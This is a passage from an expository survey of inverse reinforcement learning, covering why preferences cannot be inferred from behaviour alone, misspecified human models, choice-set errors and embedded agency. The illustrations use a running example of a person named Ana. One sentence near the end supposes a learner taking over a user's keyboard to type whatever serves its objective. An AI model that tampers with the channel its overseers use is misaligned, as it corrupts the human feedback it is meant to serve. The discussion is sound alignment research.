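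When the learner can't choose the tasks, it might face the same one every time and never identify θ, but it can copy what the person did the first time. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's proposed policy falls short of the best by more than ε and the person has to demonstrate a better one. If the reward depends on d features, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. In the worst case, any algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε).

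These guarantees require Ana to choose optimally. If she absent-mindedly takes coffee at 50p, the search will continue in the wrong half of the range. Repeating each offer would deal with random slips, but not with systematic ones. If Ana never looks at prices under a pound, she will take coffee at every price the learner tries, and the learner will infer that coffee is worth £1 more to her than tea. Further tasks of the same kind will not correct this error.

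### When more tasks don't help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong study a learner that doesn't know how the person chooses. They write the human model as a planner p, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. Like Christiano, they assume the learner knows π exactly, so observing the person further wouldn't help it.

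At least three explanations fit Ana's record of choosing coffee on 88 mornings out of 100. The calculation of β in the last section gave βΔ = 2, where Δ is the value of coffee minus the value of tea, so β and Δ could both be positive or both be negative.

| Explanation | Planner | Δ | Chance of coffee | What she would like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy coffee lover | Boltzmann, β = 1 | 2 | 88% | Coffee |
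| Perverse chooser | Boltzmann, β = −1 | −2 | 88% | Tea |
| Habit | Coffee 88% of the time, whatever the rewards | 0 | 88% | Either |

The perverse chooser prefers tea but tends to pick whichever drink she likes less. This is an implausible theory of Ana, but it assigns every possible record of her morning choices exactly the same probability as the sensible theory does.

Charging 50p for coffee can expose a perverse chooser only if the learner already knows that Ana would rather keep her money. At that price, the noisy coffee lover will take coffee 82% of the time, as calculated earlier. A perverse chooser who likes having money will take it about 92% of the time, more often than when it was free, because the charge makes coffee a worse choice. But a perverse chooser who dislikes having money will also take it 82% of the time. The habit still fits too, if it is described as "88% when coffee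 is free and 82% when it costs 50p". A complete policy covers every price and every task, so a planner that simply contains the policy will never make a wrong prediction.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove this generally in their no-free-lunch theorem. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns the reward function into the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. They compare the theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

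Acting cautiously doesn't protect the learner either. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Everitt and others to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose drinks can be worth anything from −1 to 1. If Ana loves tea and hates coffee, a helper that always brings coffee could lose 2 each time. One that tosses a coin would lose 1 on average, half as much, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

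### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An obvious response is that the learner should prefer simpler explanations, as scientists do. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The universal prior uses the same idea. They then construct three degenerate pairs that are compatible with any policy:

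- An indifferent planner, which returns the policy whatever the rewards are, with a reward of 0 for everything. This is the habit.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. On this account, Ana wanted coffee on exactly the 88 mornings when she had it and tea on exactly the other 12.
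- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function negated. Here Ana picked the worse drink every single morning.

(Their formal setup has deterministic policies, but they note that it can also represent ones that look random.)

To see why these are simple, suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a billion bits long. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to any compatible pair produces her policy. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be more than 100 bits shorter than the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If that also takes 100 bits, each degenerate pair is within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair. Every sensible pair (p, R) also has a twin (−p, −R), with the opposite planner and the opposite reward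 function, which takes only a couple of extra minus signs to write.

A 200-bit advantage is negligible next to a billion bits, but it would be overwhelming under the universal prior. If the shortest description of Ana's policy were a sensible planner paired with her real preferences, the prior could still heavily favour that pair. To rule this out, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the claim that any sensible pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the policy. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments. A sensible pair would have to quantify every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions that people judge differently. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people's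 reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions.

The conjecture is plausible, but the claim that simplicity favours the wrong explanations depends on it. The proven results show only that good and bad explanations may differ little in length. Small differences depend on the programming language used to measure them, so they are poor evidence about Ana. Rohin Shah, introducing a forum post by Stuart Armstrong on the same result, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he thinks it suggests that the complexity penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

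### Adding assumptions about what people want

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and no observation could establish them. Relying on them means giving up the premise that behaviour alone should be enough. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree. There is a slight tension between this argument and their emphasis on how much these judgements vary, but people may well agree about blatant mistakes and disagree about subtle ones.

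A normative assumption can be far shorter than the reward function it picks out. Suppose a robot's code has one part that scores outcomes and another that chooses the action with the highest score. The assumption "the reward is whatever the scoring part calculates" takes one sentence to state, even if the scoring part is a million lines long. Nobody has found a part like that in the human brain, so an assumption that worked for people would have to be more complicated.

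Seeing how an agent works inside does not always reveal what it wants either. Armstrong describes an agent whose entire program is to press button A until an outsider presses button X, then press B until the outsider presses X again, and so on. The same program fits three interpretations. The agent may want to press A, in which case pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press B, in which case the outsider has released it from a constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys.

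In the comments, one reader replied that a few obvious constraints would rule out the absurd explanations. The reader gave the example of having picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Given that the sandwich was the better choice, a learner can discard every theory on which the reader is perverse or indifferent. Armstrong answered that a vast number of other reward functions would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He suspected that the task would look harder once someone wrote the constraints out. The reader then tried, sketching a scoring rule that combined accurate prediction, a preference for rewards that favour what people actually do, and penalties for complexity.

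The reader is right about the perverse chooser, but in practice a learner has to choose between explanations that are all fairly sensible. Ana may skip Sundays because she forgets or because she wants a day off, and facts about knives and sandwiches don't help the learner decide which. Assumptions that look harmless can also mislead the learner. One proposal was that people must be better at getting what they want than someone acting at random. Another commenter asked what would follow if human actions were making a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. The learner might then infer that people want the dystopia.

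### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn how a person plans instead of having a researcher specify it. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who wanted the opposite and consistently planned against their own wants would behave identically. So they also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

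Their demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14 × 14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One agent was optimal. Five had biases: a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter like Alice and Beth, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve.

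The learned planner was a neural network that takes a grid and a reward function and returns a policy. In the version with known rewards, the researchers gave the network the rewards for 7,000 training grids. They then held the trained network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the demonstrator's policies on 1,000 other grids. In the near-optimal version, they first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured the true reward those plans earned as a percentage of the maximum.

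| Learner's assumption | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice, network as planner | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Boltzmann choice, network as planner | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Rewards known in some tasks, planner learned | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Near-optimal choice, planner learned | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Neither, planner learned | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Optimal choice, exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% |

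(For the near-optimal version with an optimal demonstrator, the main text gives 86.2% and the appendix 88.5%.)

With the same network, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is much smaller than the loss from the network's imprecision, since an exact planner reached 98.1% with the optimal demonstrator. Over all twelve demonstrators, however, the exact planner did worse than the learned planners. It scored at least 87% with every noise-free demonstrator, including the biased ones, but only 8.7% with two of the noisy ones. An exact planner that allowed for noise better might have beaten the learned planners.

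The run with neither assumption is the most relevant to Christiano's argument. Without the initial training on an optimal agent, the network and its inferred rewards predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in grids with new walls 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% with that training. So the model with the more accurate predictions had the useless rewards. Its score was also 2.6% for every demonstrator, which suggests that the rewards contained no information about any of them and that the predictions came entirely from the planner, much as in the habit explanation of Ana's coffee.

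The successful versions no longer assume that the planner could be anything. They can reasonably assume that the rewards for some tasks are known in a simulation, where the researchers chose them. With real people, somebody would have to supply those rewards, and Shah and colleagues didn't test their methods on people. They also acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that a person uses the same planner across tasks, because people may have different biases in different areas of life.

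### Beliefs and preferences together

Ana might also leave her plant dry because she is wrong about what watering does. Let q be how much she thinks watering raises the chance of a healthy plant tomorrow. If she is otherwise optimal, she will skip watering whenever its cost c is greater than γqh, where h is the value of a healthy morning. Suppose c = 1 and γ = 0.9. She will skip watering if h = 2 and she underestimates its effect, with q = 0.5, or if h = 1 and she correctly judges its effect, with q = 1. Her choice depends on q and h only through their product, so a Boltzmann-rational Ana would also behave identically in the two cases.

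In their survey of August 2026, Rawat and Rust explain the general problem by counting unknowns. Ana's policy consists of two numbers, her chance of watering a healthy plant and her chance of watering a wilted one. From these the learner would have to recover four rewards, four beliefs about what each action does in each state, and a discount factor. Economists make the problem solvable by adding restrictions, each of which gives up some part of it:

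- **Rational expectations** means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The learner can then estimate the beliefs from what actually happens, but it will interpret any false belief as a preference.
- If the rewards are known, the learner can recover beliefs instead. One study did this for professional tennis players, by assuming that a server wants only to win the game.
- An "anchor" action has a known reward in every state. Readers of serialised fiction can always stop reading, for example, and researchers set the value of stopping to 0.
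- Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards up to a constant, but the learner still has to know how the person chooses.

A wrong restriction can still fit the observed behaviour well. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability always reproduces the behaviour perfectly. This treats everything Ana does as something she likes for its own sake. If she waters her plant only so that it will be healthy tomorrow, the learner will infer that she enjoys watering and predict that she will keep doing it after she switches to a plastic plant.

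Rawat and Rust also describe successes, in which a model estimated from one group of people accurately predicted how another group would respond in a field experiment. This is good evidence that the restrictions can be close enough to the truth for forecasting, but weaker evidence that the model has separated preferences from mistakes, because either can lead to the same forecast. Rawat and Rust say there is still relatively little work on how to tell whether people choose badly because they can't optimise or because their beliefs are irrational.

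### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask what an observer can learn about a person's bias from their choices alone, and whether intervening helps. Their simulated person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown chances of success. Before each choice, the person guesses each option's chance by sampling from their current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest guess. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

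Suppose Ana is trying out lunch places, where each meal is either good or bad. She recognises a good meal with probability u and mistakes a bad meal for a good one with probability v. If a place serves good meals a fraction μ of the time, her meals there will seem good a fraction uμ + v(1 − μ) of the time. With u = 0.75 and v = 0, places that are good 80% and 40% of the time will seem good 60% and 30% of the time. An unbiased person with the same starting beliefs, whose local places really are good 60% and 30% of the time, will make choices with the same probabilities as Ana. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can distinguish the two people by their choices. In their simulations, standard classifiers given up to 800 choices were right 50% of the time.

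This confusion is harmless if we only want to recommend a lunch place, because the better place still seems better to Ana. It would matter if v were larger than u. Like the perverse chooser, Ana would then favour the place she enjoys less, though she would learn to do so from experience, and her choices would still match those of an unbiased person somewhere else.

Confirmation bias behaves differently, because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more confident someone is in an option, the less likely they are to register its failures, so they can keep choosing a poor option permanently. An observer can detect this by making the option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased person will give up on it while a biased person will keep choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to make the two types' next choices overlap by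 no more than 10%. A version that never forced the person to choose the option took 27 rounds, in which an unbiased person experienced about 10 failures.

The biased person in that comparison was an extreme case. With the settings that Biechy and colleagues report, this person would initially notice about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for weaker biases, but the two types' choices become more alike as the bias weakens. Forced failures can't expose Ana's fixed misperception with v = 0, because an unbiased person would respond to them in the same way. It is not yet known whether passive observation could ever detect confirmation bias. The method hasn't been validated on human users, and Biechy and colleagues think that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive. They would prohibit fabricating outcomes altogether.

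Allowing interventions drops the premise that the learner only watches. The learner can then discover parts of a person's policy that ordinary life would never reveal, such as what Ana does after sixteen bad lunches in a row. But Christiano's table already includes that entry. To infer bias from it, Biechy and colleagues have to assume that the person is one of two types, and that they know how each type learns and chooses.

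## How far a wrong human model misleads the inference

Ana can have a coffee now, which is worth 1 to her, or a cake in three days, which is worth R. She takes the coffee. A learner that assumes a daily discount factor of 0.9 values the delayed cake at 0.9³R, or 0.729R, so it concludes that R is below 1.37. A learner that assumes 0.5 can conclude only that R is below 8. Suppose 0.5 is right and the cake is worth 5. If both options were available immediately, the learner that assumed 0.9 would give Ana two coffees rather than the cake, and she would get a value of 2 instead of 5.

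*Misspecification* is a difference between the assumed human model and the way a person really chooses. Assuming a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.5 is a large misspecification. If Ana's true discount factor were 0.89, the limit on R would be 1.42 instead of 1.37, which hardly matters. No human model will be exactly right, so anyone who wants to learn values by IRL has to hope that small errors are usually this harmless. Two groups have studied whether they are and reached quite different conclusions.

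### A tiny error that ruins the inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) consider a learner that picks the reward function that makes the recorded actions most likely under its assumed human model. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the true one, which is 0 when the two models give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters, the numbers that determine the reward function.

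Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any record of behaviour. It shows that the true human model can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and the squared reward error can still be more than half of the largest possible.

In a version of their example, Ana sets a shower dial anywhere between 0 (cold) and 1 (hot), and the learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. This is correct except that, if she loves cold showers, she is a billion times likelier than the Boltzmann model implies to pick a setting in a sliver at the hot end, half a trillionth of the dial wide. Even then, she lands in it only about three times in 10,000, so the true and assumed models barely differ. But if the learner sees only one shower, set at exactly 1, it infers that she loves hot showers, when the true model would point to cold ones.

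Hong and colleagues require the record to contain the person's most likely actions. The sliver meets this requirement only in the sense that no other exact setting has a higher probability density, and Ana still almost always picks something else. They call the construction adversarial because it places the person's quirk exactly on whatever the learner recorded, and they seem right not to worry much about it.

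### When a better human model gives a better reward function

Their second theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, and the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

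average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The left side is averaged over the records that the person might produce, and the right side over the states that the person visits, given their true reward function. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the reward error.

How useful this is depends on c. In the coffee and tea example with β = 1, if Ana takes coffee on 88.1% of mornings instead of 88%, the inferred preference changes by 0.01. If she takes it on 99.9% instead of 99.8%, the preference changes by 0.7. When someone is this consistent, c is close to 0 and a tiny departure from the model can produce a large error.

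The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also work out limits for particular biases. If the learner assumes a discount factor γ̃ and the person's is γ\*, then

KL divergence ≤ 2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. This is linear in the error, but steep. Their own grid experiments had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. If the demonstrator's discount factor were 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of up to 500. At a divergence of just 5, the person's actions are typically about 150 times likelier under the true model than under the assumed one, so in this case the formula guarantees nothing useful.

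The experiments are better evidence. In three 8 × 4 grids, a simulated demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava in between. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of going astray, and others discounted the future too steeply. With either bias, small divergences led to small reward errors.

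Hong and colleagues also tested Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Demonstrators who misjudged their sideways thrust, or who had stopped training early, produced the same pattern as in the grids. Ten people then played a simplified version, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, treated the imitation as the true human model, and gave the learner various mixtures of this model and a near-optimal one. The reward error fell as the imitation's share of the mixture increased.

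This is encouraging, but the learner had only one unknown number to find in each experiment. Its human model also moved straight towards the correct one, which the experimenters already knew. Researchers who refine a human model in practice don't know the correct one, so they may fix one bias and leave another that had been partly cancelling it out, which makes the inference worse.

### What each standard model tolerates

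Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for guarantees rather than averages. They assume the learner has unlimited data and so knows the person's policy exactly. The learner then finds a reward function that would produce this policy under its own human model. The model is robust to a given departure from it if the learner always ends up with an acceptable reward function, whatever the person's true one is.

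They use two standards of "acceptable". The weaker one requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one. The stronger one requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed human model | When the optimal policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed, even if the model is right |
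| Boltzmann rationality | If the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If the model is wrong only about β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | If the model is wrong only about how random the person is |

Suppose Ana likes coffee best, then tea, then juice. She takes coffee 60% of the time, but the juice is nearer than the kettle, so she takes juice 30% of the time and tea 10%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that coffee is her favourite, but it will also wrongly infer that she prefers juice to tea, and so will bring her juice when the coffee machine breaks.

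A wrong β multiplies the whole inferred reward function by a constant, which leaves every ranking unchanged. β mattered in the earlier example, where the office starts charging 50p for coffee, because the learner already knew what a pound was worth to Ana. A wrong β therefore rescaled the inferred rewards of the drinks but not the value of the money.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. But their standards were all-or-nothing, and they expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct ranking.

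### Close models and opposite preferences

In their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that this expectation is wrong in the worst case. They replace the two standards with a distance between reward functions, called STARC. To compute it, they remove anything that can't affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as a bonus that arrives whatever the person does. They then scale both reward functions to the same size and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, optimising one reward function loses little as measured by the other.

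Skalse and Abate show that the error of a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality is guaranteed to stay below a limit ε only if the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward function is within ε of the person's real one. This condition covers people who are slightly mistaken about their own objective, but most of the biases that psychologists study don't obviously meet it.

**Small changes in behaviour.** With β = 1, Ana takes coffee 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more to her than tea, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. A human model that is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, which gives a STARC distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any human model in which the policy changes smoothly with the rewards.

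They grant that the example isn't too worrying by itself, because few people have rewards so close to zero, but they show that the problem remains even if all reward functions must have a certain size. Giving Ana an extra reward of 100 every morning, whatever she drinks, would meet that requirement, but her choice would still depend on the 0.01. A better requirement would apply to the part of the reward function that affects her choices. If that part can be neither tiny nor enormous, a small enough change in a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour can cause only a small error. Ana also loses only 0.01 if the learner brings her tea, but STARC counts this as a total failure because it compares the loss with the most she could have lost.

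A slightly wrong discount factor can make a learner infer rewards with the wrong signs. Suppose Ana can go straight home from work, which is worth 0, or go to the pub first. The pub is worth 89.5 and the journey home from it, late and tired, is worth −100. Her discount factor is 0.89, so the detour is worth 89.5 − 89 = 0.5, and with β = 1 she goes 62% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can fit this behaviour exactly by assigning −89.5 to the pub and +100 to the journey home, because −89.5 + 90 is also 0.5. It then infers that Ana hates the pub and goes only for the journey home. Planning with either discount factor, this reward function and Ana's real one disagree about whether she should go.

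Skalse and Abate prove that the same kind of failure is possible however close the two discount factors are, in any environment where actions make a difference. Their theorem shows that her behaviour is compatible with the bad explanation, but not that a learner would choose it. Here the learner could also have chosen 0.5 for the pub and 0 for the journey, which gives the right advice. The closer the discount factors are, the larger the cancelling rewards have to be, so a learner that considers only modest rewards has some protection. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidate reward functions could help, provided the true one is still among them.

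A learner that is wrong about what actions do can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose someone walks across a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. The person gets a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. A step to the right is worth 1 on average, so the person tends to go right. A learner that thinks the floor is dry infers that the person likes moving right. But on a dry floor every step goes straight, so this person would be better off going left.

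### Why the two conclusions differ

Hong and colleagues end with what they call an "optimistic message", while Skalse and Abate call their results a serious challenge to using IRL to learn preferences. Their theorems do not contradict each other, and the conclusions differ partly because the papers measure error differently. If the learner takes Ana's preference for coffee to be −0.01 instead of 0.01, the squared distance is 0.0004 and the STARC distance is 1. If it instead doubles all her rewards, the squared distance may be very large, but the STARC distance is 0.

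The two papers also treat ambiguity differently. Hong and colleagues assume that the record fits only one reward function, so that they can study misspecification alone. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases. It is false in the pub example, where the tiny error in the discount factor misleads the inference through this ambiguity. Skalse and Abate also object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues never establish whether it usually holds. They themselves require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, so a single contrived counterexample is enough to defeat it.

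STARC seems the better measure for a learner that will act on what it infers, because it reflects how much worse the resulting decisions could be. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't do this. They don't guarantee performance in new environments, because someone can always construct one that magnifies a small disagreement between two reward functions. Their experiments are probably the better guide when a learner has to estimate one or two unknown numbers in a familiar task, but the pub example is a better guide when it has to infer a person's values more or less from scratch and then pursue them somewhere new. Neither group measured how often real people's behaviour leads a learner to the bad explanation.

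### Options the person never had

A learner can have the right rule for how Ana chooses and still be wrong about which options she was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the Boltzmann formula, the robot sums over both packets when it should include only the one the shopper saw. With only one option, the probability of choosing it is 1 whatever the shopper's preferences are, so the robot should infer nothing about them from the purchase.

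Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across 20 × 20 grids containing lava to find out which mistakes of this kind do the most harm. They gave the person and the robot different lists of possible routes, then compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that had the person's true list. In the typical case the wrong list made no difference, and some wrong lists helped. When both lists included the best route, the average loss was also close to zero.

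The serious failures came when only the robot's list included the best route and the person's list included routes that the robot's did not. The average loss was then 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. When the robot's list included everything on the person's list, the average loss was 0.23.

Suppose Ana avoids sugar, but a vending machine has only cola and an even more sugary energy drink, so she buys the cola. A learner that assumes she chose from cola, juice and water wrongly infers that she loves sugar, because cola is the most sugary of the three. If the learner had also included the energy drink among her options, her choice would have provided some evidence that she avoids sugar.

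Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards long lists, but a long list doesn't always prevent large errors. In another of their experiments, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot's list included every route the person had considered, but the robot still learned badly wrong rewards, with a loss of 0.67.

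A learner can mistake a reflex for a choice. In a 2017 essay, *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner watching a film in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the learner's software labels the blow as an action, the learner will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values. The footage doesn't show the mental processes that would determine whether the blow should count as evidence.

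### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans explain that more data may not expose a wrong human model, because a wrong model can predict behaviour better than a nearly correct one. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work in order to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that models the person as enjoying boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that models the plan could get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the plan works and misses two days, it scores 98. Selecting for accuracy then favours the first learner, which would give the person more boring work after they succeed.

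The details of a person's behaviour might reveal their plan, since people study differently for an exam than for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think this argument is reasonable but not something to rely on. For example, linguists expected models based on grammatical structure to predict text better than models that treated it as a string of words, but for a long time the simpler models predicted it better.

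The available data make the problem worse. Internet companies have short records of many people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one. When companies do have long records of one person, those records have systematic gaps. For example, a company may see a student reading course notes every day but never see the exam.

Their other example is someone who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. The work has a utility of −1, and finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. Steinhardt and Evans ran a learner that assumed optimal choice plus random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person wrote it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate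 returned roughly to its starting point. A learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring. Adding the right bias helped a good deal, but Steinhardt and Evans knew in advance which bias to include.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies reward functions that are meant to carry over to new environments. It guarantees that if a reward function close to the true one explains an imperfect expert's behaviour, the learned reward function transfers about as well as the expert does. A wrong β again only rescales the rewards. The guarantee covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, which is much the same kind of departure that Skalse and Abate had already found to be tolerable. It doesn't cover the smoker who wants to quit, because no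 reward function close to the smoker's real one explains smoking every day.

Errors also arise because people change while the learner is watching them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier attempts to model human error assume that the person's policy is fixed. Hong and colleagues included half-trained demonstrators in their Lunar Lander tests, but each one stayed at the same stage of training.

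*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that inference can be very brittle when the human model is wrong, and proposes doing without an explicit one. Its learner trains on behaviour from tasks with known rewards and learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour. Researchers then don't have to specify how people err, but the method makes the same assumptions as the known-rewards experiments by Shah and colleagues.

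## Why it is hard to say which part of the world is the human

The results on wrong human models all start from a record that is right about who did what. When the learner reads "healthy, water", Ana really did water a healthy plant, even if the learner then misreads her reasons. A learner with only a camera in her kitchen has no such record. To produce one, it needs a definition of Ana that answers five questions:

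- Which matter belongs to her? Her glasses and the coffee in her stomach are hard to classify.
- Which events are her inputs, and which are her actions? Tipping the watering can is an action. Sneezing on the plant probably isn't.
- What makes someone the same person later? Ana may come back from holiday with short hair and a tan, and it is still her plant.
- At what level of description does she want things? She wants a healthy plant, and has no opinion about its molecules.
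- Does the definition still pick out Ana once the learner can act? A learner that can edit messages or order medicine can change the very thing that the definition refers to.

People answer such questions all day without noticing. Writing down an answer that a program could apply is much harder.

### Agents inside the world they act on

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace the difficulty to a picture of agents that most theories share. They illustrate it with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same kind of parts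 as everything around her, so other things can alter her.

Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, is an extreme case. It combines a universal prior with perfect planning. At each step AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward, and its defining formula has a separate symbol for each. AIXI considers every computable environment, but no computer could run AIXI, so it can't appear in any of the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

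The decision processes used in IRL separate a fixed list of actions from the world. Nobody has such a list for Emmy. Light reaching her eyes affects what she does next, but so do heat, alcohol and a blow to the head. If her world is big enough to contain a copy of her, it isn't even clear which body's movements are her outputs.

*Embedded Agency* is mostly about designing AI systems. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that people are in Emmy's position as well. He argues that we can't point to anything in the world that is the human's complete output channel and nothing else. Giving the learner a probability distribution over possible channels wouldn't help, because none of the candidates is right.

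One commenter disagreed, arguing that people do have channels and that the only problem is that nobody can make one safe from tampering. This is reasonable for a narrow task, since a keyboard in a locked room carries only Ana's typing. But the keyboard doesn't carry her sigh when she reads the reply, and a learner might infer more about her values from the sigh than from the typing.

A policy is also harder to define without a boundary between the human and the world, because it covers situations that never arise. If Ana never lets her plant wilt, the learner still has to specify what she would do with a wilted one. This is easy to define for Alexei, because we can put a different picture on his screen. Emmy's choice is another fact about the world that contains her, and since she takes only one action, Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means to say that she chose it over something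 worse. Wentworth adds that people's wants can also depend on things that never happen. For example, he enjoys a meal more if he didn't have to pass up another that was nearly as good.

### A cat and a second user

Suppose a learner counts everything typed on Ana's keyboard as coming from Ana. Wentworth describes three ways this can go wrong. A cat may walk across the keys. A programmer may then add a filter for the cat's typing that also removes some confusing but important messages from Ana. Or the learner may take over the keyboard and type whatever serves its objective.

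The cat does less damage than one might expect. Suppose the office has a key for coffee and a key for tea, and Ana presses coffee 88% of the time, which gave βΔ = 2 in the earlier example. If a cat makes a fifth of the presses and hits either key equally often, the share of coffee falls to 80.4% and the estimate of βΔ to 1.4. The learner attributes the cat's presses to Ana and infers that her preference is weaker or that she is more careless, but it still brings her coffee.

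A second person does more harm, because people don't choose at random. Ben shares Ana's terminal, orders as often as she does, and likes tea as much as she likes coffee. Half of the orders are now for coffee and half for tea, so the learner infers one person with no preference. If Ana always orders in the morning and Ben in the afternoon, the learner can predict the orders better by assuming one person who likes coffee before lunch and tea after it. This theory predicts the orders as well as the correct one until one of them changes routine without the other, such as when Ben takes a week off.

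### Answers written by a chatbot

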